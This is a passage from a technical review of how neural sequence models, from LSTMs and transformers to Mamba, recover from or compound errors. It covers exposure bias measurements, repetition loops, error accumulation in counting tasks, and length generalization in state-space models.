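A fourth view holds that networks fail to return to their path much less often in practice than the arguments so far suggest. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how much worse language models write after their own text than after real text. The difference was around 1% on most measures and did not grow as the text got longer. The models also wrote reasonable text after badly distorted openings, an ability the researchers call self-recovery. The final version of the paper is *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021).

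### Switching the prefix

If exposure bias does serious damage, a network should write noticeably better after real text than after text it generated itself. He et al. tested this by giving a network the opening of a Wikipedia article followed by one of four prefixes: the real continuation, the network's own continuation, the real continuation with its words shuffled, or words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The network then generated the rest of the text on its own.

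The test used a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM with three layers of 600 units. Both had been trained by teacher forcing on Wikitext-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia. Both generated text by random sampling, drawing each word with the probability the network gave it.

After prefixes of 100 words, He and colleagues saw no clear difference between the network's continuations of real text and of its own text. Shuffling the words in the prefix did less harm than one might expect. Given 120 shuffled words from an article about an Australian air force officer named Headlam, the transformer wrote that a wing commander had replaced him in October 1942. Even random words led to text with some basic grammar. The LSTM behaved similarly.

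### Two ratios

To put numbers on this, He and colleagues defined two ratios. The first compares the next 20 words after each kind of prefix:

EB-M = (score after true prefixes) / (score after the network's own prefixes)

The score is a standard measure of quality or diversity, such as BLEU, and a ratio above 1 means the network generates worse text when it continues its own prefixes. For the transformer, five scores gave ratios between 0.998 and 1.008 at prefix lengths from 20 to 60 words. One diversity score rose from 1.002 to 1.008 over that range, and the others stayed flat. The LSTM's ratios were also around 1.01 or lower.

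EB-M takes no account of whether the new words fit the prefix. The second ratio does, because it compares predictions for the single next word:

EB-C = (prediction error after the network's own prefixes) / (prediction error after true prefixes)

The prediction error is the average distance between the network's probabilities and the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so He and colleagues treated the 16-layer transformer's probabilities as the true ones and trained a 4-layer transformer on text the larger network had generated. For the 4-layer transformer, the ratios lay between 1.00 and 1.03 and showed no upward trend. The smaller network was a poor copy, with a perplexity of 84 on real text against 24 for the larger one, so it had plenty of error that could have been amplified.

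An artificial example shows how a network can do badly on this measure. Suppose the four sequences AA, AB, BA and BB are equally common, but a network starts with A 90% of the time. Its second prediction is exact after B and off by 0.4 after A. Its average error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 after true first symbols and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 after first symbols it generated, so EB-C is 1.8. He and colleagues argue that teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a network, because the openings a network generates most often are normally those it saw most often in training, and it should predict best after those.

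Human judges largely agreed with the automatic scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations at 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words generated by the transformer. They rated consistency with the preceding text at 3.93 and 3.80, respectively. The consistency gap of about 3% probably overstates the harm, since it is harder to judge a continuation as consistent when the prefix is worse.

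The ratios do rise when the damage is large. With shuffled prefixes, EB-M based on BLEU rose from 1.06 at 20 words to 1.10 at 60, and EB-C was about 1.88 at every length.

### What self-recovery means

He and colleagues also had the transformer generate some words after the shuffled stretch, and scored only the text after them. The remaining loss shrank as this gap grew. This experiment tests recovery from a perturbation, which most studies of exposure bias do not.

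However, these scores only show that the quality of the text recovers. Under random sampling, two runs from the same prefix soon differ even without a disturbance, so there is no single undisturbed path to return to. A story in which the wrong character has died may be just as fluent as the original, and the scores would count it as a full recovery.

A network that ignores its history can also have good ratios. He and colleagues mention a model that picks each word independently of the previous ones, which would pass their tests easily but write nonsense. Huszár's ideal network under scheduled sampling is robust for the same reason. The ratios therefore need to be read alongside the quality of the text. They also cover only about a paragraph, because the longest prefixes tested were about 100 words.

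### Networks that are not chaotic but get stuck

When a text generator samples words at random, each word gives it a new chance to leave a bad stretch. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, studied generation without this randomness. They trained a plain recurrent network and an LSTM on *Anna Karenina*, about 400,000 words, and then always fed back the most probable word as the next input. They started about 15,000 runs per setting, using every word in the vocabulary as a first input, and continued each run for thousands of steps.

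No run was chaotic. Every one ended in a repeating cycle of words, although the cycles became much longer with training.

| Passes through the training data | Average cycle, plain network (words) | Average cycle, LSTM (words) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 39 | 27 |
| 20 | 234 | 2,408 |
| 30 | 182 | 3,713 |
| 40 | 101 | 4,018 |

A network with a fading memory almost has to end up repeating itself if it always picks the most probable next word. Suppose that the next word depends only on the last k words, as it nearly does in a contracting network. There are finitely many sequences of k words, so one of them must eventually recur. The network then picks the same next word as before, and the same words after that.

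This result and Laurent and von Brecht's can both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because the networks were trained differently. Laurent and von Brecht's LSTM had learned to use input, and it behaved chaotically once its inputs were set to zero. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou's test without input used networks that had also been trained without it, and every run went to a single fixed point.

A network can be free of chaos and still fail to recover. If a generator is caught in a cycle that attracts nearby states, it returns to that cycle after a small disturbance, so its largest Lyapunov exponent can be well below zero. But it never gets back to ordinary text. There may also be many such cycles, and a disturbance could move the network permanently from one to another. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou measured how long the cycles were, but not whether a disturbed run returned to the same cycle.

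They suggest that designers encourage chaos to keep networks out of these cycles. Chaos would stop exact repetition but would not ensure that the text makes sense. Random sampling also breaks cycles, and it has the advantage of drawing words to which the network assigns high probability.

### How a loop strengthens itself

When a transformer repeats a sentence, it can become more likely to repeat it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a transformer with 750 million parameters the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. In the second copy, more than 90% of the words were more probable than in the first. The probabilities rose with each further copy until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words.

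A sentence's probability rose faster if it was high to begin with. Always choosing the most probable word produces such sentences, which helps explain why it leads to loops so easily. Sampling often picks less probable words, so its sentences are less prone to repeat, and it has a chance of leaving a repetition that has started.

Training can weaken the effect. Xu and colleagues built artificial passages that repeat one sentence and trained the transformer to reduce each word's probability by a fixed factor in every new copy. With a factor of 0.5, a word with probability 0.4 in one copy should have probability 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. This training greatly reduced repetition without making the transformer worse at predicting real text. Ordinary training contains hardly any examples of how to stop repeating a sentence, because human writers almost never repeat a whole sentence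 immediately (the rate in Wikitext-103 is 0.02%).

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) attributes repetition more to the training data. Across five datasets, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and a training method called repetition dropout reduced the repetition substantially. The two explanations are compatible, because real text is full of repeated names and phrases, and a network that learns to copy those may go on to copy whole sentences.

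Loops reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, but QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned from, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

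A perfect copy of the larger model would not loop more than the original, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a major cause. They give a simple account of how this can happen. Suppose that the training text makes progress with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3, but progress means choosing the right one of five paths, and the model can't tell which is right. The best it can do is give each path 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. Going back is now the most probable single choice, so a model that always takes the most probable choice goes back every time. Small transformers trained on a graph puzzle with these probabilities did loop heavily at low temperature. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token.)

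In one case, Pipis and colleagues gave the larger model the smaller model's text from just before its final loop. The larger model, also choosing the most probable token each time, made good progress, so the text didn't cause every model to loop. Raising the temperature made the choice of tokens more random and got rid of most loops. But it didn't correct what the smaller models had learned, and they still wrote much longer answers than the larger one.

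### Evidence that errors compound

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from He and colleagues. They start from the worst-case bound for imitation learning, T²ε, where ε is now the average error per step on true text. If errors did not build on one another, the total would be only Tε, and they report the excess over that:

excess error = (total error − Tε) / Tε

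The experiments used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a transformer. It received 50 tokens from a Wikipedia article and generated continuations of up to 512 tokens. A second copy of GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia, served as the standard for correct predictions. The excess depended heavily on the method used to choose each word.

| How the network chose each token | Excess error (%) | Repeated four-token sequences (%) |
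|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 61 | 90 |
| Beam search (tracks the five most probable continuations) | 70 | 81 |
| Random sampling | 39 | 19 |
| Random sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25 | 16 |
| Random sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35 | 17 |
| Random sampling from the top 94% of probability | 49 | 22 |

In human text, about 3% of four-token sequences were repeats. Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity hardly reflects how errors build up. Its logarithm had a correlation of almost 1 with the average error on true text, but only 0.40 with the error per step on the network's own text.

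Their description of the total error as growing almost with the square of the length is easy to misread, because the quadratic part was small. That part comes from the excess, which grew roughly in proportion to the length. An excess of 61% means 1.6 times the error of a network whose mistakes never build up. The worst case for a text of 500 tokens would be 500 times that error.

### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

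EB-C compares the error on the network's own text with the error on true text at one prefix length, and the excess error makes the same kind of comparison over a whole continuation. With random sampling, He and colleagues' ratios correspond to an excess error of up to 3%, while Arora and colleagues found 39%.

Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

- Arora and colleagues' texts were up to 512 tokens long, so slow deviations had much more time to build up.
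- They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can dominate the average. The distances in EB-C are bounded.
- Their standard of correctness had extra training on Wikipedia, and the network under test did not. If its text gradually became less like Wikipedia, this would count as accumulated error even if the text was good. He and colleagues avoided the problem by training their smaller network on the larger one's output.

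Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each matters. The effect of the rule for choosing each word is clearer, because Arora and colleagues changed only that rule, keeping the network and the standard the same. Always picking the most probable word produced about one and a half times the excess error of plain random sampling and nearly five times the repetition. The experiments by He and colleagues tested only random sampling, including a version limited to the 40 most probable words. Their results are good evidence about sampled text, but they do not show that a network recovers when it always picks the most probable word.

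The loops also do not have to come from a mismatch in training. A network trained by teacher forcing learns the probabilities of words, so the matching way to generate text is to draw words with those probabilities. Always taking the most probable word instead can produce strange text even when every prediction is nearly right. Comparisons between decoding rules are therefore a poor guide to how much harm teacher forcing itself does.

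### Tasks with one right answer

Open-ended text tolerates deviations because many continuations are acceptable. In a calculation, a mistake leaves a wrong number in the text, and later steps use it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

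That alone does not show that errors cause further errors. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half after 69 steps. So Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell over time too.

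Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of them were wrong. The more errors this history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also did worse when it had some. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. This result is strong evidence that errors compound, because they varied only the errors and kept the rest of the task the same.

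The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the preceding text, or that leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of the text may help. Removing old turns from the history also reduced the effect in models that did not reason first.

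A model that makes no new mistakes may still never recover from an earlier one. If it adds every number correctly after one error, its total stays wrong by the same amount, just as an error persists in the unit whose state is a running total of its inputs. Serval (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The model numbered a list of records as it processed them, always choosing the most probable token and without reasoning first. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

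Around step 100, Serval changed one number in the model's earlier output to 10 more than the true count. After another 16 to 20 steps, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. When Serval stated the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

The records were still in the text, so the model had the information it needed to recount them. Instead, it evidently just added 1 to the last number, which is what the task asked for. Serval therefore takes the result as evidence about the model's behavior, not about any particular mechanism inside it.

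One correction was often not enough. In another experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before every message, and the count went wrong within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs. A separate set of runs received a single reminder of the correct count after the first error. Of the 15 runs that needed it, 8 then stayed correct for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again. Another 5 never returned to the correct count. With a reminder at every step, no run went wrong.

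These experiments are compatible with the results of He and colleagues. A language model can return to fluent text after a shuffled paragraph and still carry a wrong number forward indefinitely, because fluency does not depend on that number.

### Pushing a language model off course

The terms "attractor" and "basin" don't apply directly to most of these language models, because they are transformers. A transformer has no recurrent state apart from its text. It computes each token from the tokens before it, and anything it stores to save time is derived from those tokens. The process forms a loop because each token the transformer writes becomes part of its next input. As long as the text keeps growing, the transformer never receives exactly the same input twice, so it can't have a fixed point in the strict sense. Random sampling also means that one text can lead to many different continuations.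 To say that such a system has an attractor is therefore to hypothesize that its text tends to return to a certain kind after something pushes it away.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested how large a perturbation must be to have a lasting effect. In the main experiment, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly continued its own text for 30 steps. At a chosen step, Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens written to resemble a natural continuation. He converted the recent text into a vector at each step, grouped similar texts by their vectors, and compared each run with a matching run without the insertion.

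The share of runs that ended in a different group from their twins reached 50% at about 40 inserted tokens. But random sampling alone led 35% of pairs to end in different groups when neither run was disturbed. The insertion therefore accounts for only about 15 percentage points at that length, and for no more than about 32 at any length up to 400 tokens.

Whether the change lasted depended on how much of the text stayed in the model's context. When Kaplanski kept only the latest 12,000 characters, at most about 36% of runs were pushed out of their original group and ended outside it. Only about 16% were still in the group the insertion had first moved them to. When the model kept its full history, the share outside the original group reached 50% with about 400 inserted tokens and 75–80% with 1,500.

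The shorter memory helped because it no longer contained the inserted text after 10 to 15 steps. This resembles recovery in a contracting network, where the effect of an old input fades, and it has the same drawback. Kaplanski points out that a loop that soon loses a harmful insertion will also lose a helpful correction. He also states that the groups are measurements of similar texts and do not prove that the model has attractors in the classical sense.

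In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) makes the stronger claim that false answers are attractors that are easy to enter and hard to leave. He used random sampling to generate 20 responses to each of 61 prompts with Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false answers. For example, when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, it sometimes wrote Naypyidaw and sometimes Yangon, and the rest of its response was consistent with the city it had named.

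Akarlar then paired correct and false runs from the same prompt and, at a single step, copied one layer's internal activity from one run into the other. Copying from a false run into a correct one made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. Copying in the other direction corrected the answer in at most 33.3%. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Each single-layer figure comes from 24 trials on eight prompts.

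This large asymmetry may have a simpler cause than a deep basin around the false answer. When Akarlar reran these prompts without interference, the model answered correctly only 10.4% of the time. If copying activity between runs only disrupted them and made the model answer afresh, most correct answers would be lost and few false ones would be corrected. Ruling this out would require comparing the 68.5% with how often an equally large but unrelated disturbance spoils a correct answer. Akarlar ran such controls only for corrections.

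He also argues that correcting a false answer takes sustained intervention, because the correction rate at layer 20 rose from 12.5% when he intervened at one step to 33.3% when he intervened at four. But the same one-step intervention at that layer gave 20.8% and 29.2% in his other tests. With so few trials, the apparent benefit of intervening at more steps could easily be chance.

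## Whether training on more states is enough

When a recurrent language model reads a book, every input word comes from the book, so the model's own mistakes never enter the input. Many such models still fail when the book is longer than their training sequences. The words are still like those in the training data, so the failure must come from the state. Long texts are therefore a cleaner test than closed-loop generation of the idea that networks fail in states that did not occur in training.

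Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, call this idea the unexplored states hypothesis. If every training sequence starts from a state of all zeros and stops after 2,048 tokens, the network is trained only on the states it can reach in that time. A longer text leads it to other states, which it handles badly if long training has fitted it closely to the early ones.

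Most of their experiments use Mamba, a family of language models whose layers have the update

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

where Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the current input. For given inputs, the new state is a linear function of the old state plus a shift, which makes each layer a linear recurrent model. The entries of Aₜ that scale the old state always lie between 0 and 1, so two copies of a layer that receive the same inputs can only move closer together, though perhaps very slowly. Mamba's failure on long texts is thus not a case of small deviations growing within a layer.

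### How the breakdown shows itself

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured perplexity at each position in the text. They define a network as handling longer texts if its perplexity at later positions never exceeds the best value it reached within the training length. A network could meet this modest standard using only the latest 2,048 tokens, but the official Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models do not meet it.

Networks trained on longer sequences handled long texts better, and larger networks needed longer training sequences. Training on more tokens, however, made performance on long texts worse. A Mamba-2 network with 85 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, began to fail on longer ones only after about 13 billion tokens, 7.5 times the amount that a common rule recommends for its size. One would expect this if the network had overfitted to early states. In a smaller network, raising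 the learning rate more gradually at the start of training also made long texts harder to handle.

The states also change as the text gets longer. In the official Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the numbers in the state is almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. Most of the change comes from a few heads, the parallel parts into which each layer divides its state. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper change in the model with 1.3 billion parameters. On one collection of texts, the largest state norm rose from 175 at 2,000 tokens to 893 at 4,000 and 1,331 at 8,000, then stayed near 1,150 up to 64,000. The state remained bounded, but outside the range it occupied in training.

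To see how the early part of a text affects a prediction, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu introduced a measure they call Effective Remembrance. It compares the network's prediction after reading tokens 0 to T with its prediction after starting afresh at token t:

EffRem(t) = ½ Σ |q(w | x₀ … x_T) − q(w | xₜ … x_T)|

Here q is the probability the network gives to w as the next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A value of 0 means that the first t tokens make no difference, and a value of 1 means that the two predictions share no likely token.

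For the official Mamba-2 models at position 8,192, the value was already high when only the earliest tokens were missing. Goomba Lab's *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, a blog post accompanying the paper, objects that the next word should depend mainly on recent words. It suggests that a network whose state always starts at zero uses the first few tokens to move the state quickly away from zero, and so overfits to them.

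When t is small, both readings are several times longer than the training sequences, so the measure may be comparing two bad predictions. A high value then shows that the early tokens disturb the output, not that the network remembers anything useful about them. The value should also be high if the task is to recall something from the beginning.

### Starting from states the network really reaches

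If unfamiliar states are the problem, training need not use longer sequences. It can start short sequences from states like those that occur late in a long text. Like scheduled sampling, this puts the network into states that ordinary training leaves out. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four kinds of starting state, each more realistic than the one before:

- Random noise: every number in the state comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and one fixed spread.
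- Fitted noise: the mean and spread match those of the states at the end of training sequences, separately for each layer and head.
- State passing: the network starts from the state in which it finished a different, unrelated sequence. One time in ten it starts from zero instead, so that it still learns how to begin a text.
- Truncated backpropagation through time: the network reads a long text in chunks and starts each chunk from the state at the end of the previous one. Gradients stop at the boundaries between chunks.

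They trained three official Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps with each method, about 0.02% of the original training, and tested them on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement | Fails | Fails |
| Fitted noise | Large improvement | Large improvement | Fails |
| State passing | Works | Works | Works |
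| Truncated backpropagation | Works | Works | Works |

(According to the blog post, random noise fails on the smallest model too.)

The states in training have to be ones the network really reaches. Random noise also gives the network new states, so variety alone isn't what helps. Fitted noise matches the average and spread of each head, but every number is drawn independently. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect that the numbers in the largest model depend on one another in ways that independent draws don't reproduce. Similarly, in captioning, practice on the network's own words helped more than practice on random ones.

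After 500 steps, only about 0.1% of the original training, networks trained on 2,000-token sequences could process 128,000 tokens without a rise in perplexity. State passing also repaired Mamba-1 and two other linear recurrent designs. After this training, the 130-million-parameter model's state had a higher norm than before at almost every position, but the norm no longer changed much beyond the training length. A large state therefore does no harm if the network has learned to handle it.

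Wang (2024), in *LongSSM*, had already tested carrying the state over from one training sequence to the next. A Mamba network with 30 million parameters, trained on sequences of 32 tokens that each started from a zero state, had difficulty beyond 1,024 tokens. An identical network that carried its state over continued to predict well up to 32,768. But the method made training a larger network, with 140 million parameters, severely unstable. The network that carried its state over also did worse when Wang shuffled the test texts, so that it started from states left by unrelated texts, as networks do when trained with state passing.

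### Reading on and remembering are different tests

A network can keep a steady perplexity without using distant tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu added three tasks whose answers depend on those tokens.

In the passkey task, a network reads a long stretch of filler containing a short number and has to repeat the number at the end. Mamba-2 models were trained on 2,048-token versions of the task with fitted noise as the starting state, whereas state passing would have started them from the unusual state just after the answer. They then solved texts at least twice as long as models trained from a zero state could, and the 780-million-parameter model was perfect at 256,000 tokens. However, the filler repeats the same few sentences, so a network can learn to store almost none of it.

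BABILong is harder because it scatters the facts needed for a question through ordinary text. State passing and truncated backpropagation both clearly improved the 780-million-parameter model, which performed reasonably at up to 256,000 tokens. For the copying task, the researchers trained small networks from scratch to repeat sequences of 50 to 100 tokens, then tested them on sequences of 300. State passing raised accuracy per character from 0.27 to 0.47, a large gain, but the network still got more than half the characters wrong. Familiar states let a network keep working, but they don't ensure that it has stored the information it will need.

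These tests show that the network can work in the states that long texts lead to, which is only part of recovery. None of them disturbs the state and checks whether the network returns to its path.

### The rival explanation: a network that never learned to forget

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, explain the same breakdown by crowding. In Mamba-2, each head multiplies its whole state by a single decay factor αₜ between 0 and 1 before adding the new token. After t steps, the state is a sum of everything the network has read, with token i weighted by αᵢ:ₜ, the product of all the decay factors since then. To retrieve token s, the network queries the state with a vector C that matches Bₛ, and receives

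yₜ = αₛ:ₜ(C·Bₛ)xₛ + Σ αᵢ:ₜ(C·Bᵢ)xᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. The first term is the stored content and the sum is interference. The interference would vanish if every other B were perpendicular to C, but each B has only 128 components, so at most 128 of them can be perpendicular to one another. As the text grows, the overlaps accumulate unless decay removes old tokens. Training sequences that never fill the state give the network no reason to learn that.

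The passkey task supports this account. Official Mamba-2 models were almost perfect within 8,000 tokens and did poorly beyond 16,000, even when the passkey was very near the end. A network that had merely forgotten the distant past would still have recalled a recent number, so the old tokens must have been spoiling the new ones. (Chen and colleagues give the training length of these models as 8,000 tokens, whereas Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give 2,048.)

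In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that three of eight heads kept more than 99.7% of the first token's strength after 8,000 tokens. They then made the network forget, without retraining it. In one version, they multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999 and every B by 0.75. Over 10,000 steps, the change to the decay factors alone leaves an old token with 37% of the strength it would otherwise have. In another version, they subtracted the contribution of all tokens older than a fixed window. Both versions made long texts easier to predict, although the first made short ones harder.

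They also looked for the training length at which a network learns to forget. They trained Mamba-2 networks of several sizes at different lengths, gave each one a million tokens, and counted it as failing if its loss ever exceeded twice its maximum within the training length. The threshold, in thousands of tokens, closely followed

5.172N − 4.469

where N is the size of the state in millions of numbers. The formula gives about 20,000 tokens for the 130-million-parameter model and 62,000 for the 370-million one. A network can learn to forget and still hold on to something distinctive. After further training on long sequences of ordinary text, the 370-million-parameter model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens.

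### What would tell the two apart

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Subtracting old tokens empties the state, but it also leaves a state much like the one the network would have reached by starting at the beginning of the window, and training covered such states. *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* (2025) divides a text into chunks, processes them separately and answers from the most relevant one. This method improved recurrent models on many long tasks, but its results also fit both explanations because each chunk started from a state that was uncrowded and covered in training.

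State passing is just as ambiguous, because it shows the network new states and trains it to forget at the same time. The inherited state has nothing to do with the new text, so the network predicts best if it learns to discard that state. One result suggests that forgetting is part of the effect. After state passing, a gated linear attention network that had been trained on 512-token sequences made little use of anything more than 512 tokens back.

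By default, Chen and colleagues carried the state across 12 sequences during training, so even their networks trained on short sequences reached states built up over much more than one sequence. Those below the threshold still failed. This seems to count against the unexplored states hypothesis, though their test ran to a million tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested perplexity only up to 128,000. But Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also got a 370-million-parameter model to handle 32,000 tokens by training on sequences of 2,048, far shorter than the 62,000 required by the formula. A model can evidently learn to handle at least moderately long texts without long training sequences.

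The effect of state size should be more decisive, because an oversized state causes the failure only under the crowding account. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the networks with larger states were also larger in other respects. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) varied the state size of networks that rebuild an image from patches, and found no observable effect on how well they handled longer inputs. Training length did matter, and performance collapsed once inputs were roughly four times as long as those in training. The lack of an effect from state size is evidence against the crowding account, though image patches may fill a state quite differently from text.

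A better experiment would hold forgetting fixed by freezing everything that sets the decay factors and how strongly new tokens enter the state, then training the rest of the network from carried-over states. The network should learn to read the fuller states if unfamiliarity is the main problem, but further training should help little if the stored tokens already interfere too much. A check that needs less compute would be to measure how much of the first token survives before and after state passing.

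The two accounts may also describe one process. If the spread grew with the square root of position, as a running total's does, it would double between position 2,048 and position 8,192. The spread of the 130-million-parameter model's state almost doubled over that stretch. This single match is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if some heads barely forget. Such heads both collect interference and move the state away from where it was in training. Lu, Huang and colleagues trace the drift to the fixed part of the decay, whose values can be too close to 0 or 1, and improved long-text performance by rescaling those values in trained models.

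Some failures of memory fit neither account. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave Mamba-2 models a name and then a phone book in which to find it, so the models needed to store only one number. The models still did badly on long phone books. Marking the right entry with a single word more than doubled one model's accuracy. The gates that control what enters the state depend on each layer's representation of the token. Without the mark, it took nearly ten layers for that representation to show clearly that the entry was the one requested. The gates responded several layers later, after the token had passed many of the layers that should have stored the number. Copying the gate values for just ten tokens from a marked run into an unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level.

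### Networks that agree in training and differ afterwards

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, raise a different objection. They report that Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 all get substantially worse beyond their training length of 2,048 tokens. *Mamba-3* (2026), however, reports strong results at longer lengths on another collection of texts. To explain the decline they found, Kamber and Parhi analyze a single linear layer whose state is large enough to hold its whole training context, which rules out crowding during training as a cause.

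The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of past inputs, with one weight for each delay. Training on sequences of length T determines the first T weights and says nothing about later ones. Suppose that T is 2 and the correct weights are 1 for the latest input and 0.5 for the one before. A layer with one state variable that halves at every step gives the weights

1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, …

A layer with two state variables, one that vanishes after a step and one that doubles, can give

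1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, …

if the readout combines them in the proportions 0.75 and 0.25. Both layers have zero error on every training sequence, but only the first is usable on longer ones. Kamber and Parhi prove that the freedom is complete in their setting. The recurrent matrix can have any eigenvalues at all, subject to the usual pairing of complex ones, and still belong to a network with the lowest possible training error.

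The way training proceeds affects which of these networks it produces. In their experiments, learning rates high enough to bring training to the edge of instability produced networks that did worse on long sequences. Among those runs, raising the rate further worsened the later behavior and favored larger eigenvalues in the part of the state that affects the output. They conclude that training length alone can't explain the failure and that a theory must include how gradient descent reaches one solution rather than another that is equally good.

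This amends the unexplored states hypothesis more than it refutes it. Training on too few states leaves the network's later behavior unconstrained, and that behavior then depends partly on the learning rate. This also suggests why truncated backpropagation works. When a sequence starts from a state that contains earlier inputs, the weights for longer delays affect the training error, so a layer like the second one no longer fits perfectly.

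### Showing the network the problem again

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained networks from their own intermediate states and then tested recovery directly. They worked on an earlier version of the puzzle-solving networks that Bear and colleagues made contracting. These networks are trained on small puzzles and then solve larger ones by repeating their step more times. The first such networks often found a solution and then ruined it if they kept running, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking.

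The first part of their remedy changes the training. With a limit of m steps, they pick a random number n below m and run the network for n steps without tracking gradients. From the resulting state, they train the network to reach the solution within a random number of further steps, up to m − n. This trains it to continue from partial solutions, including ones that contain its own errors, without relying on the step number. The second part, which they call recall, feeds the original puzzle back into the network at every step.

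One task was to compute, for each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The networks trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on 512-bit strings. Networks with both recall and the new training solved 97.1% of the test strings, and networks with neither solved none. Always setting n to zero, so that training never began from partly finished work, lowered the score to 90.3%. But networks with the new training and no recall solved hardly any of the strings.

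The results were similar for mazes. After training on 9 × 9 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes, networks with recall alone solved 83%, and every network without recall failed. Training on more states helped in both tasks, but was far from enough on its own.

The recovery tests suggest why. Bansal and colleagues ran a network with recall on a maze for 50 steps, then replaced its whole state with zeros, and it rebuilt the solution. When they instead swapped in the state from a different maze, the network returned to solving the original maze, which was still in its input. A network without recall would have lost all information about the original maze in both tests. With recall, the change in the state at each step shrank as the network ran, so it was apparently approaching a fixed point determined by the puzzle.

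Even this combination gives no guarantee. Bear and colleagues constrained such networks to contract because unconstrained ones very often did poorly on larger puzzles. Looped transformers, which apply one transformer block repeatedly, have had similar trouble. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes one that followed every 12-link chain correctly but only 1.6% of 30-link chains. The researchers transplanted the recurrent state between runs on short and long inputs, and traced much of the failure to the state becoming less usable on long inputs. *PAR* (2026) also identifies drift of the state as a cause of failure, and limits it by rescaling each token's state to its original size at every pass.

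A language model with a fixed-size state reads each word once and can't return to earlier words. State passing can train it to keep predicting sensibly from an unfamiliar state, because recent words are usually enough to continue a text. But if a disturbance has erased a name or a passkey from the state, this training can't recover it unless the text mentions it again.

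## Whether a network can produce complex patterns and still return to them

Without input, a network that contracts everywhere settles at a single fixed point, so it can't write a word or play a tune. Networks that produce long, varied patterns by themselves usually have strong recurrent connections, which tend to make them chaotic. Experiments eventually showed that one network can combine rich activity with the ability to return to its path, at least near the paths that training covered.

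### Why strong random connections produce chaos

The usual model is a large network with random connections:

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + input

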